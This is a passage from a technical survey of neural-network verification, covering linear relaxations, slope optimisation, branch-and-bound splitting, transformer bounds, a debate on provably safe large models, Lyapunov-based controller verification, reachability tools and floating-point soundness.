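1. For each nonlinear node, find an interval [l, u] that contains its input.
2. Choose one linear function below the operation and one above it on that interval.
3. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. Replace each neuron in it by one of that neuron's linear bounds, and continue backwards until only the network's inputs remain.
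4. Find the smallest or largest value of the resulting linear function on the input box.

For an upper bound, the verifier in step 3 replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper function and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower function. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. Step 4 is easy because each input contributes separately. To maximise a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, the verifier takes the upper end of xᵢ's range where aᵢ is positive and the lower end where it is negative.

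On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Substituting both into the two-neuron network gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

Both neurons are also at least 0, so the enclosure is [0, 1], which is exact. Interval evaluation needed a split at x = 0 to reach the same result.

Step 1 uses the same procedure: the verifier treats each earlier neuron as if it were the output and bounds it once from below and once from above. To bound the neurons in the tenth layer, the verifier must substitute back through the nine earlier layers. Kern and colleagues note that the total work grows with the square of the number of layers. Interval bound propagation computes the intervals for step 1 faster, but they are wider, which loosens the linear functions in step 2.

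A linear-programming solver could also minimise or maximise the output subject to all these inequalities at once. If every activation has exactly one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, then under mild conditions backward substitution finds the same output bounds much faster.

### The ReLU, the sigmoid and the product

A ReLU with input z in [l, u] equals z if l ≥ 0 and equals 0 if u ≤ 0, so in both cases the linear bounds are exact. The neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u. Since the ReLU is convex, its graph then lies below the chord between the endpoints:

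ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower function, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The sigmoid σ curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so a chord may cross its graph. A verifier can instead choose a slope m and shift the line mz up until it lies above the sigmoid. The smallest shift that works is

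b = max (σ(z) − mz) over z in [l, u].

The maximum occurs at an endpoint or where the sigmoid has slope m. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which equals m when σ(z) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), so there are at most two points to check besides the endpoints.

On [−2, 2], for example, the slope m = 3/16 gives σ(z) = 3/4 or 1/4, so z = ln 3 or −ln 3. The largest of the four candidate values is 3/4 − (3/16) ln 3 ≈ 0.544, and the smallest is about 0.456. The sigmoid therefore lies between 3z/16 + 0.455 and 3z/16 + 0.545. These lines are 0.09 apart, while the interval for the sigmoid on [−2, 2] is 0.76 wide.

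For a product xy, McCormick's inequalities give two lower planes and two upper planes, but backward substitution can use only one plane on each side. That plane can be a weighted average of the two, because averaging two valid upper bounds gives another, and the same holds for lower bounds. For example, x(1 − x) on [0, 1] is the product xy with y = 1 − x, and its upper planes are x and y. Using x alone gives an upper bound of 1. Averaging x and y with equal weights gives 1/2, the same bound as all four inequalities together.

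### Adjustable slopes

The relaxation that fits one neuron most closely may not give the best bound on the output. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2)

on [−1, 1]. It returns 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1/2, and 1/2 from there on, so its true range is [0, 0.5]. Interval evaluation gives [−0.5, 1].

For an upper bound, the verifier needs an upper function for the first ReLU and a lower function for the second. This gives

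y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 1/2).

The right side is linear in x, so its maximum is the larger of its endpoint values, 1 − α/2 at x = 1 and 3α/2 at x = −1. A common rule is to pick the α that minimises the area between a neuron's two linear functions. The second ReLU's input lies in [−1.5, 0.5], which is mostly negative, so the rule gives α = 0. The resulting bound of 1 is no better than interval evaluation. With α = 1, the bound is 1.5. The best choice is α = 1/2, where the two endpoint values are equal and the bound is 0.75. Adjusting the first ReLU's lower slope in the same way raises the lower bound from −0.5 to −0.25.

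α-CROWN, from 2021, searches for good slopes by gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each slope would affect the output bound, adjusts all the slopes, and repeats. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid relaxation, so the verifier can stop the search at any time and still have a sound bound.

The search can be slow because each step repeats the backward substitution. Kern and colleagues tested α-CROWN on 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Twenty optimisation steps for each output bound raised the number of verified images from 27 to 33, but increased the total time from 16 to 3,185 seconds. For a similar tanh network, the number rose from 10 to 20, with a similar increase in time.

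### Relaxations for general activation functions

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions that combine several operations. GELU, which appears in BERT and many other language models, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Swish is x times the sigmoid of x, and Mish is x tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)). A verifier can include a hand-written relaxation for each such function or decompose it into smaller operations. Decomposition makes the network deeper and, because x occurs twice in each function, introduces the dependency problem.

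Kern and colleagues' SLiR method relaxes the whole activation function in one step. It fixes a slope and computes the shift exactly as in the sigmoid example. If no formula gives the points where the function has a particular slope, SLiR encloses the function between two piecewise linear functions. It builds this envelope once, before the slope search, which then checks only the ends of the linear pieces.

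Proving that the envelope is valid requires only a Lipschitz constant L. If f(a) is known, f(x) cannot be below f(a) − L|x − a|. For example, if L = 1 and f is 0 at both ends of [0, 1], f cannot fall below −1/2 on that interval, and it could equal −1/2 only at x = 1/2. SLiR evaluates f there next, which raises the guaranteed lower bound unless f(1/2) is −1/2. It repeats this until the bound is close enough or it reaches an iteration limit.

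Any slope gives a valid line, but many slopes are useless because another line is tighter almost everywhere on the interval. SLiR searches only the slopes that occur on the boundary of the convex hull of the function's graph. In one example with 1 − exp(−eˣ), these slopes range only from 0.057 to 0.125. Without the restriction, the first step of gradient descent could make the bounds much worse.

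Kern and colleagues tested six activation functions on convolutional networks, using 100 images for each network. The MNIST networks had hidden layers of 1,568, 784 and 256 neurons. The networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, had hidden layers of 2,048, 2,048, 1,024 and 256. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of images verified after slope optimisation. The columns marked "limit" count the images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any sound verifier could verify.

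| Activation | MNIST: α-CROWN | MNIST: SLiR | MNIST: limit | CIFAR-10: α-CROWN | CIFAR-10: SLiR | CIFAR-10: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arctan(x)² − x | 3 | 25 | 88 | 3 | 16 | 59 |
| GELU | 70 | 75 | 92 | 14 | 21 | 60 |
| x tanh(x) | 9 | 86 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| 1 − exp(−eˣ) | error | 32 | 85 | error | 28 | 39 |
| Mish | 6 | 66 | 92 | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Swish | 47 | 76 | 86 | 5 | 23 | 61 |

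On MNIST, the difference is smallest for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a hand-written relaxation, and much larger for Mish, which α-CROWN decomposes. α-CROWN also took longer than SLiR on Mish (16,172 seconds against 6,213) because decomposition adds operations that increase the network's effective depth. On the six-layer sigmoid network, α-CROWN and the exact version of SLiR both verified 33 images. SLiR's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't decompose functions that lack hand-written rules, and it needs much less code to support them.

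For most of the CIFAR-10 images without a known counterexample, neither method proved robustness. Some of these images may have counterexamples that the attack missed. For the rest, the bounds are too loose, and a complete verifier would continue by splitting.

### Splitting at internal nodes

α,β-CROWN can split the input box and process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor, according to Li and colleagues. For networks with many inputs, it can instead split the range of a value inside the network.

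For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2), the verifier can split the first ReLU's input at zero. When x ≤ 0, both ReLUs return 0, so y = 0. When x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x and the second has an input in [−1/2, 1/2]. The second ReLU then lies between x − 1/2 and x/2, so y lies between x/2 and 1/2. The two cases give the exact range, [0, 1/2], which no choice of slopes could prove without a split.

Here the neuron's input is x itself, so splitting the neuron also splits the input box. Deeper in a network, a condition such as z ≥ 0 usually cuts through the box at an angle or along a curve. The verifier can ignore the cut and still get a valid bound, but it loses information.

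β-CROWN, also from 2021, includes the condition in the bound. If z ≥ 0, then F ≤ F + βz for any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on F + βz over the whole box is also an upper bound on F wherever z ≥ 0. Let F = −x₁ − x₂ and z = x₁ + x₂ on [−1, 1]². Without the condition, the upper bound on F is 2. With β = 1, F + βz is zero everywhere, which proves that F ≤ 0 on the half of the box where z ≥ 0. The verifier optimises β by gradient descent along with the slopes.

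A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a verifier that splits there needs at most 2ᵏ cases for a network with k unstable neurons. A sigmoid or a sine stays nonlinear however often the verifier splits it, so the position of each split matters. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues developed GenBaB, a method that α,β-CROWN uses to choose splits for general nonlinear operations.

GenBaB considers splitting the inputs of every nonlinear operation. For each candidate, it estimates how much the output bound would improve if the verifier replaced the current relaxation with the tighter ones on the two halves. Because a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, GenBaB substitutes back only as far as the candidate node and reuses the linear functions that already bound this node in terms of the network's inputs. The smear rule for splitting inputs serves a similar purpose, but GenBaB's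 estimate accounts for the change in the relaxation.

GenBaB chooses split points from a table built before verification. For many possible input intervals, it searches for the point that makes the relaxations on the two sides as tight as possible. The sigmoid on [0, 8] shows why the midpoint may be a poor choice. The vertical gap between the chord and the parallel tangent is 0.27. Splitting at 4 reduces the gap to 0.14 on the left and 0.01 on the right. Splitting at 2 instead gives gaps of 0.04 and 0.06, because most of the curvature is near the left end.

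The best point to split a sine is not obvious either. On [0, 3π/2], the midpoint, 3π/4, is better than the natural choice of π, where the curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. Splitting at π leaves a gap of 1 on the left and 0.21 on the right. Splitting at the midpoint leaves gaps of 0.57 and 0.28, even though the right half then contains the change in curvature.

For a product xy on [a, b] × [c, d], McCormick's upper and lower bounds are each (b − a)(d − c)/4 away from the product at the centre. Halving either range halves this error, so the product alone gives no reason to split one operand rather than the other. The better choice depends on how the split affects the network's output and on which other operations use the same operand.

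Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. A verifier can decompose it into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products, then split the input ranges of the nonlinear steps. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU activations, and on recurrent networks and small vision transformers, which contain products of two uncertain values. They also applied it to a power-grid problem that combines a network with nonlinear equations.

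### Depth and network size

Linear bounds remove one reason that intervals widen with depth. Suppose one layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes (z₁ + z₂)/2 and (z₁ − z₂)/2. Together, the layers return x₁ and x₂ unchanged. Interval evaluation doubles the width of both values, so after ten such pairs of layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Backward substitution simplifies the formulas to x₁ and x₂, so the intervals do not widen.

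Nonlinear operations still introduce error. Wider input intervals increase the error of each unstable ReLU and make more neurons in later layers unstable. In a deep network with a large input region, linear bounds can grow exponentially too, though usually more slowly than intervals.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. One VNN-COMP benchmark, first used in 2022, is based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified allow changes to as little as a single pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel leaves most neurons with narrow input intervals, so relatively few are unstable. The MNIST network with six layers of 500 sigmoid neurons is far smaller, but α-CROWN could verify only a third of the test images when every pixel could change.

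Training a network with interval bound propagation favours weights that keep the bounds narrow. This can make the network much easier to verify than an ordinary one of the same size, but it may also reduce accuracy. Results for networks trained this way therefore do not show that a verifier could handle an existing network trained only for performance.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine information from different parts of the input through attention. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each part of the input. It multiplies each query by each key to get a score, applies softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to average a third set of vectors. The scoring and averaging steps both multiply quantities that depend on the input, whereas an ordinary affine layer multiplies the input by fixed weights.

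Softmax has a severe dependency problem. With two scores in [−1, 1], each exponential lies in about [0.37, 2.72] and their sum in [0.74, 5.44]. Dividing these intervals bounds each weight by [0.07, 3.70], although no weight can exceed 1. The first weight also equals 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)), and evaluating this form with intervals gives the exact range, [0.12, 0.88]. This form also gives exact ranges for more than two scores, because raising z₁ lowers every exponential in the denominator.

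Rewriting softmax does not recover relations between the scores. Suppose one query and two keys each have 64 entries, all in [0.9, 1.1]. Each score is the sum of 64 products, divided by 8, and lies in [6.48, 9.68]. A verifier that treats the scores as independent lets them differ by up to 3.2, so it bounds the first key's weight between 0.04 and 0.96. But both scores use the same query, so they can differ by at most 1.76, and the weight lies between 0.15 and 0.85. Even this exact range is wide after one attention calculation, and the next layer takes it as input.

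In 2020, Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to attention and verified small text classifiers with up to three layers against changes to one or two words. VNN-COMP later added vision transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 100,000 parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has more than four million times as many parameters. The bounds also take more computation and become looser as depth and the number of attention operations grow, so these results give little reason to expect useful worst-case bounds for a large language model.

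### The dispute over large networks

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should try to bound such models. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, proposed a list of projects to make software, hardware and AI systems provably safe. One of them is a library that formally specifies all popular machine-learning methods and provides provable bounds on their behaviour. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against the library achieving nontrivial bounds. He expected nondeterministic graphics processors and varying number formats to be too difficult to model. He supported formal verification in principle but thought the broader plan relied on it too heavily. (The bet he later agreed concerned another project, an unpickable mechanical lock.)

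Omohundro replied that a proof does not have to predict exactly what the hardware will do. It can use intervals that contain every possible value and show that the output interval does not overlap the unsafe region. Another commenter objected that for a model like Llama 3.1 405B running in 8-bit arithmetic, the intervals would grow too wide to prove anything. The commenter pointed out that interval arguments already become very loose for tiny models on toy tasks, even without rounding errors.

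Omohundro accepted that simple intervals can become very loose, and gave x − x as an example. He argued that tracking correlations, splitting the inputs and using advanced AI theorem provers could tighten the bounds. But he said that bounding complex networks such as transformers might not be fruitful. He suggested instead that a powerful AI system could produce a program, a control policy or a simple network, together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements. People would then need to check only the proof, and wouldn't have to understand or constrain the system that produced it.

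The commenter thought this would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if developers had to do it for every potentially dangerous application. Tracking correlations would help, but tracking all of them would take exponential time. The commenter also argued that some of the desired bounds may be false. The result of a long floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between runs. If an adversary could choose every order, the resulting errors might make the model act dangerously, and in that case no theorem prover could rule it out. A proof would have to assume that the errors are not adversarial. The commenter mentioned heuristic arguments as an alternative to strict proof. These estimate a network's behaviour by assuming that its errors have no hidden structure.

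Better relaxations and splitting can tighten a loose bound, but the verified transformers are so small that this remains far from practical for language models. No relaxation can repair a false bound. Using a fixed order for the additions would prevent an adversary from choosing the order, though it might slow the computation. Omohundro's proposal to verify small networks or programs avoids much of the scaling problem, but verification results for networks cannot establish whether such components could do enough useful work.

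Another approach uses knowledge of how a particular network works to find a shorter proof. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross argues that reasonably sized proofs about a network require such understanding. This would explain why methods that treat every network as a list of operations need so many cases, since they use none of the structure that training may have produced. His evidence comes from small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list, so it does not show that researchers could understand a large language model well enough to prove much about it.

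## Networks inside nonlinear control systems

When a neural network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, so a proof of stability or safety has to cover the network and the physics together. The equations of motion for a pendulum or a drone contain sines, products and quotients, which solvers like dReal accept but most early network verifiers did not. α,β-CROWN now accepts general expression graphs, so solvers and network verifiers can work on the same problems.

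### Lyapunov functions

Take a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. Let θ be its angle from the vertical and ω its angular speed. In suitable units, with some friction, their rates of change are

θ′ = ω and ω′ = sin θ − ω + u(θ, ω),

where u is the torque that the controller chooses. Suppose the controller is the two-neuron network u = ReLU(−2θ) − ReLU(2θ), which equals −2θ.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the pendulum returns to the upright position. It assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. It must be zero at the equilibrium (θ = ω = 0), positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. By the chain rule, the decrease condition is

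dV/dt = (∂V/∂θ)ω + (∂V/∂ω)(sin θ − ω + u(θ, ω)) < 0

for every state except the equilibrium. With V = 3θ² + 2θω + 2ω², the rate of change is

(6θ + 2ω)ω + (2θ + 4ω)(sin θ − ω − 2θ) = −2θ² − 2ω² + (2θ + 4ω)(sin θ − θ).

When |θ| ≤ 1, sin θ differs from θ by at most |θ|/6, so dV/dt is at most −(5/3)(θ² + ω²) and V decreases throughout this range of angles.

This does not make every starting state in the range safe. From θ = 1 and ω = 1, the pendulum immediately moves beyond θ = 1, where the bound no longer applies. However, every state with V ≤ 2.5 has |θ| ≤ 1. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. The pendulum therefore returns to the upright position. This proves that the set V ≤ 2.5 is part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which a system converges to its equilibrium.

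### One graph for the network and the physics

The expression graph for dV/dt starts from θ and ω. The controller network generally takes both as inputs and outputs u. A sine node computes sin θ, and an addition node sums sin θ, −ω and u to give ω′. A separate branch computes the two partial derivatives of V. One multiplication node multiplies ∂V/∂θ by ω, another multiplies ∂V/∂ω by ω′, and a final addition node sums the two products to give dV/dt. If V is also a network, the derivative branch applies the chain rule backwards through its layers.

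The angle θ enters the final sum through the sine, the controller and both derivatives, so the dependency problem is severe. With θ and ω both in [0.5, 0.6], the true range of dV/dt is about [−1.57, −1.06]. Natural interval evaluation gives [−2.76, 0.08], which includes positive values and so does not prove that V decreases, even though the box is small and the true range is well below zero.

The derivatives of activation functions add to the problem. The sigmoid's derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is the running example x(1 − x) with x = σ(z). For z in [−1, 1], its true range is about [0.20, 0.25], but interval evaluation gives about [0.07, 0.53]. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that composing linear relaxations of the simpler operations was also too loose. They added direct relaxations of the sigmoid and tanh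 derivatives, both of which have bell-shaped graphs, to α,β-CROWN. Near the peak, where the graph bends downwards, they use a chord as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound. In the tails, where it bends upwards, they do the opposite. On intervals that contain both kinds of curvature, they use tangents that stay on one side of the whole curve.

### Why the solver skips the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, dV/dt is zero, so the strict inequality fails in any box that contains this point, however small the solver makes the box. Nearby boxes are also difficult because the margin shrinks with the square of the distance to the equilibrium.

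A δ-complete solver has the same difficulty. It searches for a state with dV/dt ≥ 0, and the δ-weakening of this constraint is dV/dt ≥ −δ. In the pendulum example with δ = 0.001, every state within about 0.022 of the equilibrium satisfies the weakened constraint. The solver may therefore return δ-sat, and a smaller δ shrinks the set of such states but does not eliminate it.

The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, ask dReal for a state x that satisfies

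x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0),

with δ much smaller than ε. For the pendulum with ε = 0.01, dV/dt is at most about −0.017 outside the ball, for angles up to 1. With δ = 0.001, dReal would then have to return "unsat" on that range.

Chang and colleagues regard disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, but the check proves only that trajectories reach a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, not that they converge to it. A trajectory may also leave the ball again, since a ball is usually not a level set of V. In the example, the smallest set of the form V ≤ c that contains the ball has c ≈ 0.036, and trajectories that enter this larger set stay in it.

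Li and colleagues exclude a set V ≤ c₁ and verify the decrease condition for c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. They also check that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the input box. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. In their examples, the excluded set took up less than 0.1% of the estimated region of attraction. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) instead proves stability near the equilibrium separately, with a quadratic Lyapunov function, and uses an SMT solver outside that neighborhood.

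### Learning from counterexamples

For most systems, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. A program can search for one by alternating between training and checking:

1. Train a candidate V, and often the controller too, on a sample of states.
2. Ask a solver for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the sample and train again. If it proves that none exists, stop.

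*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes how both SMT and mixed-integer solvers can do the second step. The method tolerates false counterexamples, because an extra training point cannot invalidate a later proof. dReal therefore suits it, since its "unsat" answers are exact even though its δ-sat answers may be false alarms.

Neural Lyapunov Control, presented in 2019, made this combination of training and dReal well known. The training loss penalises negative values of V, positive values of dV/dt and a nonzero V at the equilibrium. Chang and colleagues used tanh networks for V, since a ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks. They initialised the controller with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear design, and V with random weights. Their test problems included landing a drone, steering a vehicle along a path and balancing a jointed robot. According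 to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the proven region of attraction was in some cases 600% larger than the one guaranteed for LQR.

These results are weaker evidence about network controllers than the paper's title suggests. Chang and colleagues note that the learned controller was almost always linear in practice, so the main network dReal had to handle was the Lyapunov function V.

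Li and colleagues also found an error in the published code for the path-following problem. The code forces the steering input to be zero at the origin, although staying on the path requires a nonzero input. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium, and the stability theorem does not apply. The solver's formula does not test this assumption because it excludes a ball around the origin. Li and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released with a 2024 paper. One applied a force of 0.3733 where the force should have been zero.

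Training on counterexamples often needs a good starting controller, and the final model may still be hard to verify. Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial describes certified training as an alternative. Since α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary tensor operations, a training program can differentiate the bounds and adjust the weights to improve them directly. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

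### Checking a level set on a box

α,β-CROWN starts from a box, but a Lyapunov proof concerns a curved set such as c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. The tutorial converts the claim into a condition that must hold everywhere in the box:

dV/dt ≤ −κV, or V < c₁, or V > c₂,

where κ > 0 sets a minimum rate of decrease. The verifier can discard a smaller box as soon as its bounds prove any one of the three. A second condition covers the sides of the box, where the motion must not point outwards if V ≤ c₂.

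c₁ and c₂ are not known beforehand. Earlier methods found them by bisection, which repeats the whole verification for each new guess. The 2025 paper's method instead adjusts them during one run. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that point. Boxes it has already verified remain verified, because the set that the claim covers has only shrunk.

For discrete-time systems, the decrease condition compares V at the next state with V at the current one and needs no derivatives. This makes the graph simpler, but the verifier must also prove that the next state lies in the box.

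### dReal and α,β-CROWN on the same systems

In 2025, Li and colleagues timed both programs on systems they had trained themselves. The first six systems each have two state variables, the cart-pole has four, and the planar drone has six.

| System | dReal (seconds) | α,β-CROWN (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 | 3.94 | 9,966 |
| Double integrator | 359 | 3.00 | 120 |
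| Pendulum, large torque | 1,480 | 3.64 | 406 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 1,709 | 3.94 | 434 |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 114 | 3.77 | 30 |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 142 | 3.67 | 39 |
| Cart-pole | no result | 76,443 | |
| Planar drone, limited property | no result | 209,504 | |

The paper summarises the speedup as 40 to 10,000 times, but its figures start at about 30. It does not state the hardware, dReal's tolerance or the sizes of the networks, so it is unclear how fair the comparison was. α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics processor, which would account for part of the difference, but hardware alone would probably not produce ratios that vary from 30 to 10,000. The team had also extended α,β-CROWN specifically for these problems, and the table gives only one example run for each system.

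The table also shows how quickly the difficulty grows for α,β-CROWN, which needed about four seconds for each system with two variables but 21 hours for the cart-pole. For the planar drone, it took more than two days to prove a much weaker property, that trajectories starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it. This does not establish that the drone reaches its target. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the products in dV/dt, which linear functions bound poorly. To check convergence in their three six-variable systems, they relied on an attack, which found no counterexamples. For a drone with 12 state variables, their only check was to simulate more than a million trajectories.

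No timed comparison here favours dReal, but it is still in use. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used it to confirm the Lyapunov conditions for a network that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, in a system with three state variables. That result does not show whether another verifier would have been faster.

The main reason to use dReal is that it accepts inverse trigonometric functions, integer variables and "for all" conditions. The tutorial's partial list of operations for α,β-CROWN includes the arctangent but not the arcsine or arccosine. For a small problem with such features, dReal may be the simpler choice, and it does not need a graphics processor. The tutorial presents an interface that lets α,β-CROWN run scripts written for dReal with only the import line changed. It claims that α,β-CROWN scales much better on many of the problems dReal handles,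 but it gives no timings for this.

### Following the system step by step

When no Lyapunov function is available, a verifier can enclose the states that a system can reach after each time step. OVERT, which Sidrane and colleagues published in 2022, first rewrites the system's equations in terms of functions of one variable. For example, the equations for a vehicle with speed v and heading θ contain v cos θ. With c = cos θ, the product vc can be written as a difference of two squares, as in superposition relaxation, so the only nonlinear operations left are a cosine and two squares. OVERT then encloses each one-variable function between piecewise linear functions. For s² on [0, 1], a single chord is up to 1/4 too high, and n chords of equal width are up to 1/(4n²) too high.

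A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can handle the network and the bounded equations together, as the solver OVERTVerify does. Handling them together preserves the relations between the controller and the physics, but every linear piece and every unstable ReLU adds a choice that the solver has to resolve. The method does not support smooth activation functions.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation. Its program, CLIPPER, builds one graph with a copy of the controller and the system's equations for each time step. It bounds the equations at a grid of points, then places one linear function below those bounds and one above. The slopes of these functions are adjustable, as in α-CROWN. CLIPPER can split a neuron's input or the range of a state variable at any time step, not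 just at the start. In two tests with the same number of pieces, splitting later states as well as initial ones reduced the volume of the final enclosure by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, but took 15 to 25% longer.

The paper compares six programs on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The table gives some of the times in seconds. A dash means the program failed or its bounds were too loose, and "n/a" means the program does not support the problem.

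| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OVERTVerify | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 111 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 16,348 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | n/a | 2.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | n/a | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | n/a | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | n/a | – |

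CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA 8, and OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach 4 each. Four of the properties are false, including the one for the airplane, and a program counted as solving those problems if it computed the reachable states. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties, and no program proved the other two.

CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN but analyses the network and the physics separately. CLIPPER's better results are consistent with the idea that analysing both in a joint graph helps, although the two programs also differ in other ways. CORA gave the tightest final enclosures on six problems, and CLIPPER did so on two. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because CLIPPER reports each set of states as a box, which fits badly when the set rotates.

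On the unicycle, CLIPPER's method of bounding v cos θ as a whole took 12 seconds. Decomposing the expression and bounding the cosine and the product separately took 88 seconds but gave an enclosure with less than a third of the volume. For Mish activations, however, decomposition gave looser bounds, so the better choice depends on the function and the relaxation.

dReal was not part of this test. All the programs worked on versions of the systems in discrete time, so the proofs cover a numerical approximation of the motion, as in the iSAT3 study of the cart-pole.

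### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that a system is safe for 50 steps does not cover the 51st. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) avoids this limit by starting from an existing proof that the physical system stays safe forever if its controller always chooses from a set of allowed actions. The verifier then only has to prove that the network's choice is always in that set.

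The rules for allowed actions often contain polynomials. For example, suppose a car closes in on the one ahead at relative speed v and can brake at a rate B. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of more than v²/(2B). Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The second part of the method, Mosaic, extends them to polynomials in four steps:

1. Enclose each polynomial between piecewise linear bounds, computed with OVERT.
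2. Divide the input region into parts on which the input conditions are linear, and collect all the unsafe outputs for each part into one query.
3. Give each query to a linear network verifier.
4. If the verifier reports a violation, find the surrounding region in which the network is a single linear function. Ask an SMT solver whether the original polynomial condition fails there.

An example is the network y = ReLU(x) on [0, 1] with the property y − x² ≤ 0.26. The tangents of x² at 0 and 1 give the lower bound max(0, 2x − 1). At x = 1/2 this bound is 0 and y is 0.5, so the linear verifier reports a violation. But y = x on this interval, so the SMT solver only has to check whether x − x² ≥ 0.26 has a solution. It has none, so the reported violation was a false alarm.

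The last step makes Mosaic complete for polynomial conditions on ReLU networks. It is also much easier than giving the whole network to an SMT solver, because only the network's inputs remain as variables. Grouping the outputs in step 2 reduces the number of queries. For an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, a simple expansion of the formula could produce up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000.

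Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for this problem, each with six layers of 45 ReLU neurons. Each network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. For intruders in level flight, two networks were safe, and each proof took less than half an hour. One proof depended on step 4 to remove false alarms. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

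These guarantees cover every input in the chosen ranges, not just small changes around a few examples. But Mosaic's implementation handles only ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, and the method requires an existing safety proof for the physical system. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of network controllers that are safe over unlimited time.

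## Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function over the real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. A property proved for the real-valued function may therefore not hold for the outputs the computer produces.

### Three versions of the same network

In double precision, neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so a computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and normally rounds it to 2⁵³. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ then depends on the order of the additions:

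(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

A neuron may add hundreds of terms. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. A proof may therefore concern any of three objects:

- The real-number network computes every sum exactly. In the example, the answer is 1.
- The fixed-order network uses one known precision and one known order. Its answer is either 0 or 1.
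- The deployed network may use any order that its hardware and software allow. It can return 0 on one run and 1 on the next.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding is theoretically sound. Its bounds also contain the floating-point result computed with the same sequence of operations, because rounding two numbers never makes the smaller one exceed the larger.

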